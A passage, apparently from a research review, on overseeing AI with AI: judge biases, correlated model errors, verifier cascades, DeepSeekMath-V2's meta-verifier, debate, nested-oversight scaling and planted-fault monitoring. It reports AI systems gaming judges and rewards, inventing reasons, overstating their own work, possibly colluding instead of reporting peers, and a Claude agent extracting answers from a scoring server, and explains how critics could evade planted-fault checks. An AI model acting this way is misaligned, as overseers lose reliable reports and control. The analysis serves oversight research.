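Each of the ten models showed the bias in at least one setting, though not necessarily in all. The tests were short and simple, and Khullar and colleagues did not study agents that work for hours and then review the result. They also had few natural examples of highly dangerous actions, so the effect in those cases is uncertain.

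This bias, at least, is easy to remedy by putting the patch into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. Developers may still prefer a follow-up question because it is simple to set up and takes less computation, since the model has already processed the conversation. The bias is also easy to miss, because a developer who tested the follow-up question on a fixed collection of other models' patches would get the 0.99 in the right-hand column, and might then deploy a judge that scores 0.92 on its own work.

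### Preferring what sounds familiar

Starting a new conversation does not remove another, better-known bias, in which models favour text like their own. Khullar and colleagues summarise several earlier studies of this self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this ability to its preference for that writing. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced the preference to models giving higher ratings to text they find predictable, which includes their own. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that models also favour text from related models.

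Self-preference can be hard to tell from good judgement, because the judge is choosing between different texts. If a strong model prefers its own patch to a weak model's, its patch may be better. Chen and colleagues (2025) got around this problem by using questions with known answers. They found that self-preference causes the most trouble when the judge's own answer is wrong, which is also when a supervisor is most needed. Self-attribution bias can't be confused with good judgement in this way, because the patch is identical in every condition and only the conversation around it changes.

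The billing company needs a different precaution for each bias. Opening a new conversation should stop the coding agent from defending the patch as its own, but a copy of the agent may still find the patch's style and assumptions natural. If the agent tends to assume subscriptions are monthly, a copy may not notice that a patch ignores annual plans.

### Different models, same mistakes

The obvious answer is to use a judge from another company, but that helps only if the other company's model makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because two accurate models will agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure therefore compares the agreement they observed with the agreement to be expected from each model's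 accuracy:

overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so they would agree on about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9.7 percentage points more than expected, out of a possible 18.7, which gives an overlap score of about 0.52. A score of 0 means they agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 means they always agree. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

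Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. This broadens the earlier finding about self-preference, since a judge can also favour another company's model that makes similar mistakes. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

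*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached a similar result with more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more of the same errors, but the largest and most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

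Some overlap is harmless, since two models may choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading or the answer key is mistaken, and people might choose it too. Most of this evidence also comes from questions with a fixed set of answers, and auditing a long transcript is a different task. Researchers could test whether auditors miss the same problems by giving one auditor the transcripts that another missed and counting how many it catches. Until someone does, a company shouldn't assume that a second model will catch what the first one missed.

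Better models alone may not solve the problem. A more capable auditor makes fewer mistakes, but those it still makes are more likely to be shared by other capable models, including the agent under review.

### Instructions for judging copies and successors

Developers can at least tell a model how to behave when it judges related models. Anthropic does this in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and act. When Claude is asked to evaluate or monitor other models, including its own copies and successors, it should do so as instructed and without special leniency.

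The instruction applies most naturally to deliberate favouritism, and researchers have suggested that capable models might knowingly avoid reporting one another. Self-attribution bias seems unintentional, because it appeared in models that were very unlikely to be scheming and depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation. A model could therefore try to be impartial and still be too generous.

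Khullar and colleagues' results do not show whether Claude follows the instruction, because the Claude models they tested came out in 2024 and 2025, before Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. The OpenAI investigation doesn't settle the matter for GPT-5.6 Sol either. Nearly all the agents GPT-5.6 Sol analysed ran on another OpenAI model, so its charitable accounts might reflect partiality toward a related model, but they might equally reflect a tendency to accept whatever transcript it is given. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to give it comparable transcripts from another company's agents. Hall and Thompson name this as one of the large open questions about AI oversight, and in October 2026 they were only beginning to work on it.

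A simple test would give an auditor the same transcripts several times, labelled as the work of a copy, a successor or a competitor's model, and compare the scores. This would reveal favouritism toward a name but could easily miss favouritism toward familiar work, since Khullar and colleagues found that a label alone hardly changed the ratings. A better test would also mix transcripts that the auditor's copies and successors had actually produced with transcripts from unrelated models, and compare how often the auditor missed human-confirmed misconduct in each group.

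## Does it help to have a second AI check the first?

The critic in the billing example may overlook the double charge on annual plans, or it may report a fault that doesn't exist. The company could add another AI to guard against either mistake. To catch missed faults, a second critic could read the patch without seeing the first critic's report, and the company would accept the patch only if both approved it. To catch false reports, a meta-verifier could read the first critic's report alongside the patch and judge whether the reported faults are real.

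| | Second critic | Meta-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The patch | The first critic's report on the patch |
| What it mainly catches | Faults the first critic missed | Faults the first critic invented |
| Main weakness | It may miss the same faults, and it adds false alarms of its own | It can't help when the report lists no faults |

### Why two checks may be little better than one

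Suppose each critic misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second critic also misses 20% of the faults that got past the first, so 4% get past both:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

But if the second critic overlooks 70% of what the first overlooked, 14% get past both:

0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14

The second critic has the same overall miss rate in both cases, but in the second case, most of the faults it catches are ones the first critic had already caught. Its overall miss rate therefore doesn't show how much it will help. The company needs to know how well it catches the faults that the first critic missed.

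Two critics raise more false alarms than one if either can block a patch. If each wrongly flags 5% of sound patches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block about 9.8% of them.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) shows mathematically that each additional check brings a smaller gain than the last. Faults that survive several checks are mostly those hardest for the checker to detect, so the next check is less likely to catch them. In one of Han's examples, half of all answers are wrong before checking. The checker catches 70% of wrong answers on average and never rejects a right one. The table shows how many of the accepted answers are still wrong. In the last column, two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same.

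| Checks passed | Wrong answers if checks are unrelated | Wrong answers if checks overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Things are worse if the checker never catches some kinds of fault. The share of accepted work that is right then has a ceiling, however many checks there are:

ceiling = right answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers × share that always passes)

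If half the patches are sound and 10% of the faulty ones always pass, repeated checks can raise the share of accepted patches that are sound to at most 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. Extra checks can do harm if the checker keeps rejecting certain sound patches, such as correct code in an unusual style. Enough checks may remove most of the sound patches while leaving the faulty ones that always pass.

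Han is an independent researcher and tested the theory only on synthetic data, but an experiment with mathematical proofs shows the same pattern. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on university-level proofs. A single check accepted 23% of flawed proofs. When a proof had to pass eight checks by the same model, 15% of flawed proofs still got through. If the checks' errors had been independent, less than 0.001% would have. About two thirds of the flawed proofs that passed one check also passed all eight. The test used only 94 proofs, so the percentages are rough, but chance could not explain a difference that large. The extra checks were still worthwhile, since the share of sound proofs accepted fell by only two points, from 81.4% to 79.4%.

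Different checkers should share fewer mistakes than copies of the same one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which three different monitors outperformed three copies of one monitor by a factor of 2.4, using the same amount of computing. But using models from different companies may not be enough, because capable models tend to make similar mistakes. Han cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

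A checker that uses different evidence may help more. One critic could read the billing patch while another program simulates a year of charges for every kind of subscription. Han stresses that any test for shared blind spots should use faults the company's own coding agent has made, because a checker can be excellent at catching other mistakes and still miss the ones that agent misses.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the critic's report

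The best-documented meta-verifier comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Checking final answers would not have been enough, because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer.

They began with the verifier:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had an existing model write proofs for them.
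2. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and one with a fatal error got 0.
3. The verifier read each problem and proof, described any faults and gave its own score.
4. A program compared that score with the mathematician's and rewarded the verifier for being close.

The reward was:

reward = format × score accuracy

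score accuracy = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The format term is 1 if the report has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If an expert gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the verifier earned 0.5.

This reward didn't depend on which faults the verifier described, so the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, invent the reasons and still earn the full reward. In the billing example, a verifier could correctly reject the patch but blame a nonexistent error in the tax calculation. The coding agent would then change the tax calculation, and annual customers would still be charged twice.

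Kong and colleagues tested leading models on 888 proofs that experts had analysed. GPT-5.5, on its highest setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% for sound reasons. So about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's reports. A report got 0 if all the faults it described were invalid and 0.5 if only some were. It also got 0.5 if the faults were real but it misdescribed the proof or gave a score that didn't fit them. Otherwise it got 1. The researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades and explain them, then added its grade to the verifier's reward:

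reward = format × score accuracy × report quality

The terms multiply, so if any term is zero, the reward is zero. The table shows the rewards for different reports on a proof that an expert scored 0, assuming the reports are correctly formatted.

| Verifier's report | Score accuracy | Report quality | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0, all faults real | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
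| Score of 0, some faults invented | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score of 0, all faults invented | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score of 1, no faults reported | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed equally accurate. The verifier's stated reasons had apparently improved, but it had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the increase could come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. New grades from the mathematicians would have been a better test.

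Kong and colleagues found some evidence that rewarding a verifier for good reasons also improves its verdicts. A verifier rewarded for both its reasons and its verdict caught more flawed proofs than one rewarded only for its verdict (72.1% against 67.3%), and accepted about as many sound ones. The test had 94 proofs, so the gain amounts to fewer than five. Their meta-verifier agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time, but its task was easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier because it could compare each report with an expert's analysis of the same proof. DeepSeek's had to work without an expert's analysis, as any meta-verifier must if it is to replace the experts.

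The method also works on images. In *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a verifier marks the location of an error in an image, and a program can score that mark by a fixed rule. Training the verifier's verdict and its supporting evidence with separate objectives worked better than training them jointly.

### When the experts stop labelling

DeepSeek used the verifier's scores as the reward for a second job, which was writing proofs. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples to keep up. Mathematicians could have labelled these too, but this took longer as the problems got harder. Shao and colleagues automated it:

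1. The verifier writes several separate reports on a new proof.
2. Whenever a report describes a fault, the meta-verifier assesses it several times. The report stands if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If enough of the reports that gave the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no report contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a label of 1.
5. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

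This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no figure for the agreement.

Meta-verification protects the labels only against invented faults. If a report finds nothing wrong, the instructions require the meta-verifier to treat the report's fault-finding as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the repeated reports in the first step guard against missed faults.

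Running the verifier repeatedly works well for faults that it sometimes detects. If each report has a 30% chance of catching a fault, the chance that eight reports all miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. With 64 reports, the chance is practically zero. But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of mistake at all, every report misses it and the process labels the proof correct. A proof can also get that label if one report finds a real fault and the meta-verifier wrongly rejects it. The verifier and meta-verifier may well miss the same kinds of mistake, because DeepSeek trained a single model to do both jobs.

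A wrong label can then mislead both the next verifier and the proof writer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the model in training can find and repeatedly exploit them. Random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable errors may stop the model's progress or make its performance collapse.

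DeepSeek's final proofs showed no sign of such a collapse when mathematicians marked them. For each hard problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs that fully solved their problems had passed every check, and the model could usually identify the real faults in the others. This is much stronger evidence than the rise to 0.96 because people did the marking. However, it covers only 24 competition problems, and the verifier had trained on similar ones.

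Shao and colleagues also used the meta-verifier to make the proof writer more honest about its own work. When they first asked the model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-report)

A model that writes a worthless proof scores 0 if it claims the proof is perfect and 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong. It scores the full 1 only if the proof is correct and it assesses the proof correctly.

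### Older plans for building oversight in stages

DeepSeek's training loop has three well-known predecessors, all proposed in 2018. Each is meant to help people judge work they could not judge unaided.

In **iterated amplification**, proposed by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of a model, and combines the answers. A new model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process on harder questions with copies of this better model. To check a billing system, for example, one copy might check monthly plans, another annual plans and another refunds. The method relies on the parts covering the whole question. If nobody asks what happens when a customer changes plans mid-month, the overall conclusion can be wrong even if all three answers are correct.

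**Recursive reward modelling**, from Leike and colleagues, starts with a reward model that learns from people's ratings. This model trains an assistant that helps people rate more difficult work, and those ratings train the next reward model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes successively more capable reward models helping to train more powerful systems. Every level still depends on human judgement, but people get more and more help from AI in reaching it, so an assistant that misleads them can affect the level above.

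In **debate**, a method from Irving, Christiano and Amodei, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone can recognise it once a debater points it out. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debaters in early experiments revealed details of pictures that helped a judge with limited information classify them. Debate later worked well when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, but its advantage was smaller in other tests.

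Whether debate works may depend on who judges it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological topics. Their experiments included 507 people, and they arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

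| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The AI judges began with far more right answers, so they had less room to improve, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. But in most settings the AI judges gained much less than people did. When people heard a single AI adviser argue for one answer, their accuracy didn't improve.

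Carro and colleagues also tried panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy. When similar judges discussed a case, the only judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than the only judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. The opposite was true in panels of different judges, which is another reason not to build a panel from copies of the same judge.

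Debate may be more useful for training models than for settling individual questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. In the simplest version, the judge read a solution and decided whether it was right. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

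In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solution gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic pointing out flaws. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so the critic provided 45% of the possible improvement. Accuracy then held up, which matters more because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

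In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a complicated flaw. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

All this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Syed and colleagues think it is too early to rank debate and recursive reward modelling for agents doing real work, which often has no known answers.

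### Is it easier to criticise a critique?

If checking an answer is easier than finding one, checking a critique of that answer may be easier still. People could then oversee work far beyond their own ability by adding enough levels of critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions for each task.

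At the first level, a participant answered a question. At the second, another participant read two such answers and wrote a critique that ended with their own answer. At the third, a third participant read two of those critiques and the original answers, and so on. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, each reviewer had to answer the original question. The table shows how often participants were right on the two tasks that went to a fourth level.

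| Task | Answering alone | Critiquing answers | Critiquing critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |

People improved at every level without spending noticeably more time. But someone at a higher level has also read several other people's work, so some of the gain comes from pooling their efforts. When five people answered the mathematics questions separately, their majority vote was right 81.8% of the time. This took about as much total work as producing one critique of critiques, and it accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement from 66.3% to 90.6%. The remaining improvement suggests that reading critiques also helps. The gain at the fourth level is less certain, since in mathematics it amounted to two more correct answers out of 64.

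In the next experiment, people reviewed answers and critiques by AI models on harder questions, which the models answered better than the participants did.

| Task and AI model | Person alone | Reading AI answers | Reading AI critiques | Reading AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
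| English, 7 billion parameters | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion parameters | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing the AI's answers helped people a lot. They also usually did slightly better than the AI whose work they were reading, so they weren't just copying it. The extra levels helped much less, and the last one made results worse in three of the four cases. Most of these later changes were only a few questions in either direction, so there is little sign that people keep improving as levels are added.

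AI models did worst at reviewing one another's reviews. In most tests, adding levels of the same model to critique answers, and then to critique those critiques, hardly improved on the accuracy of the first answers. When a model with 14 billion parameters read one right answer and one wrong one, it reached the right answer 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it did so only 1.1% of the time, and when it read two critiques that were both wrong, only 1.6%. Each level accepted the mistakes shared at the level below. These were small models with no special training in criticism, and DeepSeek's results show that training can help a lot.

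### How long should a chain of overseers be?

In nested oversight, each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The steps can be small, so no model has to oversee a much more capable one. But one failed step can undermine every later one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

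They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They used 14 models, leaving one out of each of two games, and each model played both roles. From the results, they gave every model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. These are Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and they predict the chance that the overseer wins:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

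Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, rise steadily with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. A simple counting game showed all three stages. For the four oversight games, they used whichever parts of this curve best fitted the results.

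The table's last column gives their prediction for a final opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | What happens as models get more capable | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseers improve, opponents do not | 51.7% |
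| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseers improve, opponents hardly do | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. The figure for Backdoor Code may slightly understate how well detection works, because more capable opponents did better mainly by producing working changes more often, and those changes were no harder to catch.

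The success of a chain is the product of the chances at each step. More steps make each opponent easier to handle but add more chances to fail. Suppose that an overseer's game rating is always 600 points above that of an equally capable opponent, that both ratings rise at the same rate as general ability, and that the final opponent is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer. The formula then gives:

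| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | +100 | 64.0% | 41.0% |
| 3 | +267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 6 | +433 | 92.4% | 62.1% |
| 10 | +500 | 94.7% | 57.9% |

A six-step chain works far better than a single step and better than a ten-step chain, but even the best chain fails more than a third of the time.

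Extra steps help only if the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable. If an equally capable opponent were 100 points ahead instead, the chance of success would be 0.18% with one step and 0.09% with two. If overseers improve faster than opponents, as in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, longer chains work better as the total gap grows because the later steps become easier. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best only for a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, a single step was best again because opponents improved too quickly.

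Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from added capability than the opponent does. That advice seems sound even if the percentages are wrong, which they may be for several reasons.

The tested models' ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so the predictions for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond any pair of models that played. The lines could bend, as they did in the counting game. The leaderboard is also an imperfect measure of general ability because it partly reflects which answers people like.

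The games are much simpler than the situations they stand for. Engels and colleagues told the opponents to act against the overseer, and a model following instructions may behave differently from one that developed a harmful aim in training. The changes in Backdoor Code would often have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

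The biggest gap is that Engels and colleagues didn't run a chain of overseers. They measured single contests and multiplied the results, which assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. If every overseer had the same blind spot, a fault that got past the first would probably get past the rest. They also assume that an opponent becomes a trustworthy overseer once it has lost, but losing didn't change the opponent in their games. A real chain would need some way to train or select the next overseer, and a test of whether that had worked. Burns and colleagues did train a short chain of models, but none of them was trying to defeat its supervisor.

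Nobody appears to have published a replication of the four games with newer models. Engels and colleagues suggest using the same method on actual training procedures and on tests in which one AI monitors another that may be trying to cause harm. They also point out that the risk accumulates if developers repeat the process for each new generation. With a 10% chance of failure each time, the chance of getting through seven generations without one is 48%.

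## What can bring the chain of overseers to an end?

The billing company now has a critic that reads every patch and a meta-verifier that reads every report from the critic. An engineer asks why anyone should trust the meta-verifier. The company could add another model to check it, but the engineer could then ask the same question about that model. Written out as an argument, the problem has four premises:

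1. Nobody should rely on an overseer unless something reliable checks it.
2. Only another overseer can check an overseer.
3. An overseer can't check itself, and overseers can't check one another in a circle.
4. The number of overseers is limited.

If the first three premises are true, every reliable overseer needs another reliable one above it, and none can appear in the chain twice. The chain would then need infinitely many overseers, but there is only a limited number, so nobody should rely on any overseer.

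People rely on auditors, judges and airport inspectors, often with good reason, so at least one premise must be false. Proposals for ending the chain differ in which premise they reject.

| Proposed end of the chain | Premise it rejects | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A proof, a test or a later result | Only another overseer can check an overseer | That it measures what matters |
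| Faults planted in secret | Only another overseer can check an overseer | Whoever plants the faults and keeps the secret |
| Supervisors that check one another | Overseers can't check one another in a circle | That they don't share mistakes or cooperate |
| People who answer for the outcome | Every overseer needs a check | Those people's attention, skill and motives |

### Who guards the guards?

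The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards themselves. He was writing about husbands who set guards over their wives, and he meant that the guards couldn't be trusted either. About five hundred years earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He distinguished the moves that an institution's rules allow from all the moves that people can make. Even if nobody can gain by switching to a different legal move, somebody may gain by breaking the rules. Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than following them. AI training has the same gap between allowed and possible moves. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find better methods for weak-to-strong supervision, but one of them extracted answers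 from the scoring server.

Hurwicz saw that guarding the guards leads to an infinite regress, and that even guards who each watch several others may run out of capacity. But he observed that societies enforce many rules fairly well. Sometimes a physical device enforces the rule, such as spikes that slash a car's tyres if it leaves a car park by the wrong exit. More importantly, some people want the rules to hold and have enough power or respect to restrain the officials below them. Hurwicz called these people "intervenors" and thought that they existed but were rare.

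Even an infinite chain of monitors might not help. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studied such a chain in which monitors care only about their own payoffs. Each can investigate the previous monitor at some cost, do nothing, or make up an accusation. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can also take a bribe to hide it.

Suppose a monitor faces a fine of 10 for a false accusation. It would pay up to 10 for a second monitor's silence, so the second needs a reward of at least 10 for reporting the offence. But that reward also tempts the second monitor to invent offences. If a third monitor exposes only half of the invented offences, the fine for inventing one has to be at least 20. The second monitor would then pay up to 20 for the third's silence, so the third needs a reward of at least 20, and the sums double at every step.

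The rewards can grow more slowly than this, but they must keep growing as long as investigations sometimes miss real guilt. Strulovici proved that if rewards have any upper limit, honest investigation breaks down along the whole chain. In his abstract, he answers "no one" to the old question of who will guard the guardians.

The proof assumes that the monitors have no ethical motives and that neighbours in the chain can make deals. Like Hurwicz, Strulovici concluded that institutions need some people who will do the right thing even when it doesn't benefit them.

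### Rahman's monitor

A selfish monitor can still have a reason to do the job if somebody else already knows some of the answers. David Rahman developed this idea in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012).

Rahman's 2010 version of the paper opens with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the money in the till each night and compare it with the bills. Only Bob knows whether he counted. If Ann pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, or for finding none, he can report that result every night without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

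In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob then has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

In the general version, an employer has a worker and a monitor. The employer usually asks the worker to work but occasionally secretly asks them to shirk, and pays the monitor only if the monitor's report matches the request. The employer doesn't need a second monitor because it already knows the right answer. The occasional shirking is essential because if the worker always worked, the monitor could report "working" every day without looking.

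Rahman points out that organisations already test workers with planted cases. US airport security adds images of bombs to X-ray screens, and police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see who hands them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks such as judging images, includes some images whose quality is already known.

### A worked case

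Suppose it costs the critic 1 unit of effort to check a patch, and checking always reveals whether there is a fault. The company secretly plants a fault in 5% of patches, and for simplicity the coding agent makes no faults of its own. The company rewards the critic for each planted fault it catches and fines it for each fault it reports in a sound patch. The critic has three options:

| What the critic does | Average payoff per patch | With a reward of 20 and a fine of 1.05 | With a reward of 30 and a fine of 2 |
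|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports honestly | 0.05 × reward − 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Approves without checking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports a fault without checking | 0.05 × reward − 0.95 × fine | About 0 | −0.4 |

Checking is at least as good as automatic approval if 0.05 × reward is at least 1, which means a reward of at least 20. It is at least as good as automatic rejection if 0.95 × fine is at least 1, which means a fine of at least about 1.05. At exactly these values all three options pay the same, so the company would set both the reward and the fine slightly higher to make checking the best option.

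Rahman's own contract replaces the fine with a second reward. At the same rate of planted faults, it would pay 20 for a correct report of a fault and about 1.05 for a correct all-clear.

The less often the company plants faults, the more it has to pay for each catch. At 1% the minimum reward is 100, and at 0.1% it is 1,000. Rahman acknowledges that real employers can't make unlimited payments. A worker who shirks on request also gets nothing done, so Rahman suggests asking for something harmless instead, such as a change in the colour of the worker's socks. That would be a poor way to train a critic, which might learn to look for similarly harmless changes and ignore the billing code.

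Rahman also addresses the regress directly. If no planted case could ever reveal a monitor's shortcut, then the monitor's reports must be exactly as informative as proper monitoring, whatever the worker does, so the shortcut does no harm. The billing company can rely on this argument only for faults it is able to plant. If nobody thinks to test mid-month plan changes, a critic could ignore them and still pass every test.

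### Planted faults and AI supervisors

Some of this is easier with software than with people. The company can insert a fault into a copy of a patch after the coding agent has finished, so no customer is harmed and the agent has no secret to give away. In Rahman's model, the worker knows about the request to shirk, and Rahman concedes that the contract breaks down if the worker tells the monitor. During training, the company could also plant faults in half of all patches, which would lower the minimum reward and the minimum fine to 2 each. The critic might then expect too many faults in real work, where they are less common.

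Other parts of the model fit AI less well. Rahman's monitor knows how to check and lacks only a reason to do it. An AI critic may be unable to find a fault, and a larger reward won't help a critic that never succeeds. A deployed critic with fixed parameters doesn't respond to payments. Planted faults are still useful then, because they show how often the critic catches that kind of fault.

The scheme is most vulnerable to a critic that can recognise planted faults. Such a critic could report those and approve everything else without checking. To make honest checking worthwhile, the company would have to pay more:

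minimum reward = cost of checking ÷ (share of patches with planted faults × share of planted faults the critic cannot recognise)

| Planted faults the critic recognises without checking | Minimum reward per catch |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Half | 40 |
| 90% | 200 |
| All | No reward is enough |

If the critic recognises all of them, it collects every reward without doing the work. Raising the reward increases the gain from honest checking and from cheating by the same amount, so the critic still does better by cheating, which always saves it the effort of checking.

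This could happen in practice, because planted faults often differ from natural ones, as those planted for CriticGPT did. The company could instead reuse faults that its coding agent actually made. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI does something similar, testing its internal monitors on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. But incidents are recorded only if somebody notices them, so these tests may leave out the faults that are hardest to see.

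### Facts that need no judge

A machine-checked proof comes closest to ending the chain. A proof assistant applies fixed rules to every step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. People still have to check that it proves the right thing. A company might prove that its software never charges the same invoice twice, but if the software sends annual customers two invoices for the same year, they will still pay double.

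Tests are easier to write than proofs but cover less. In an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026), one programming task was to calculate a member's balance from a list of charges. The AI-written code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, yet it passed the checks supplied with the task. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero.

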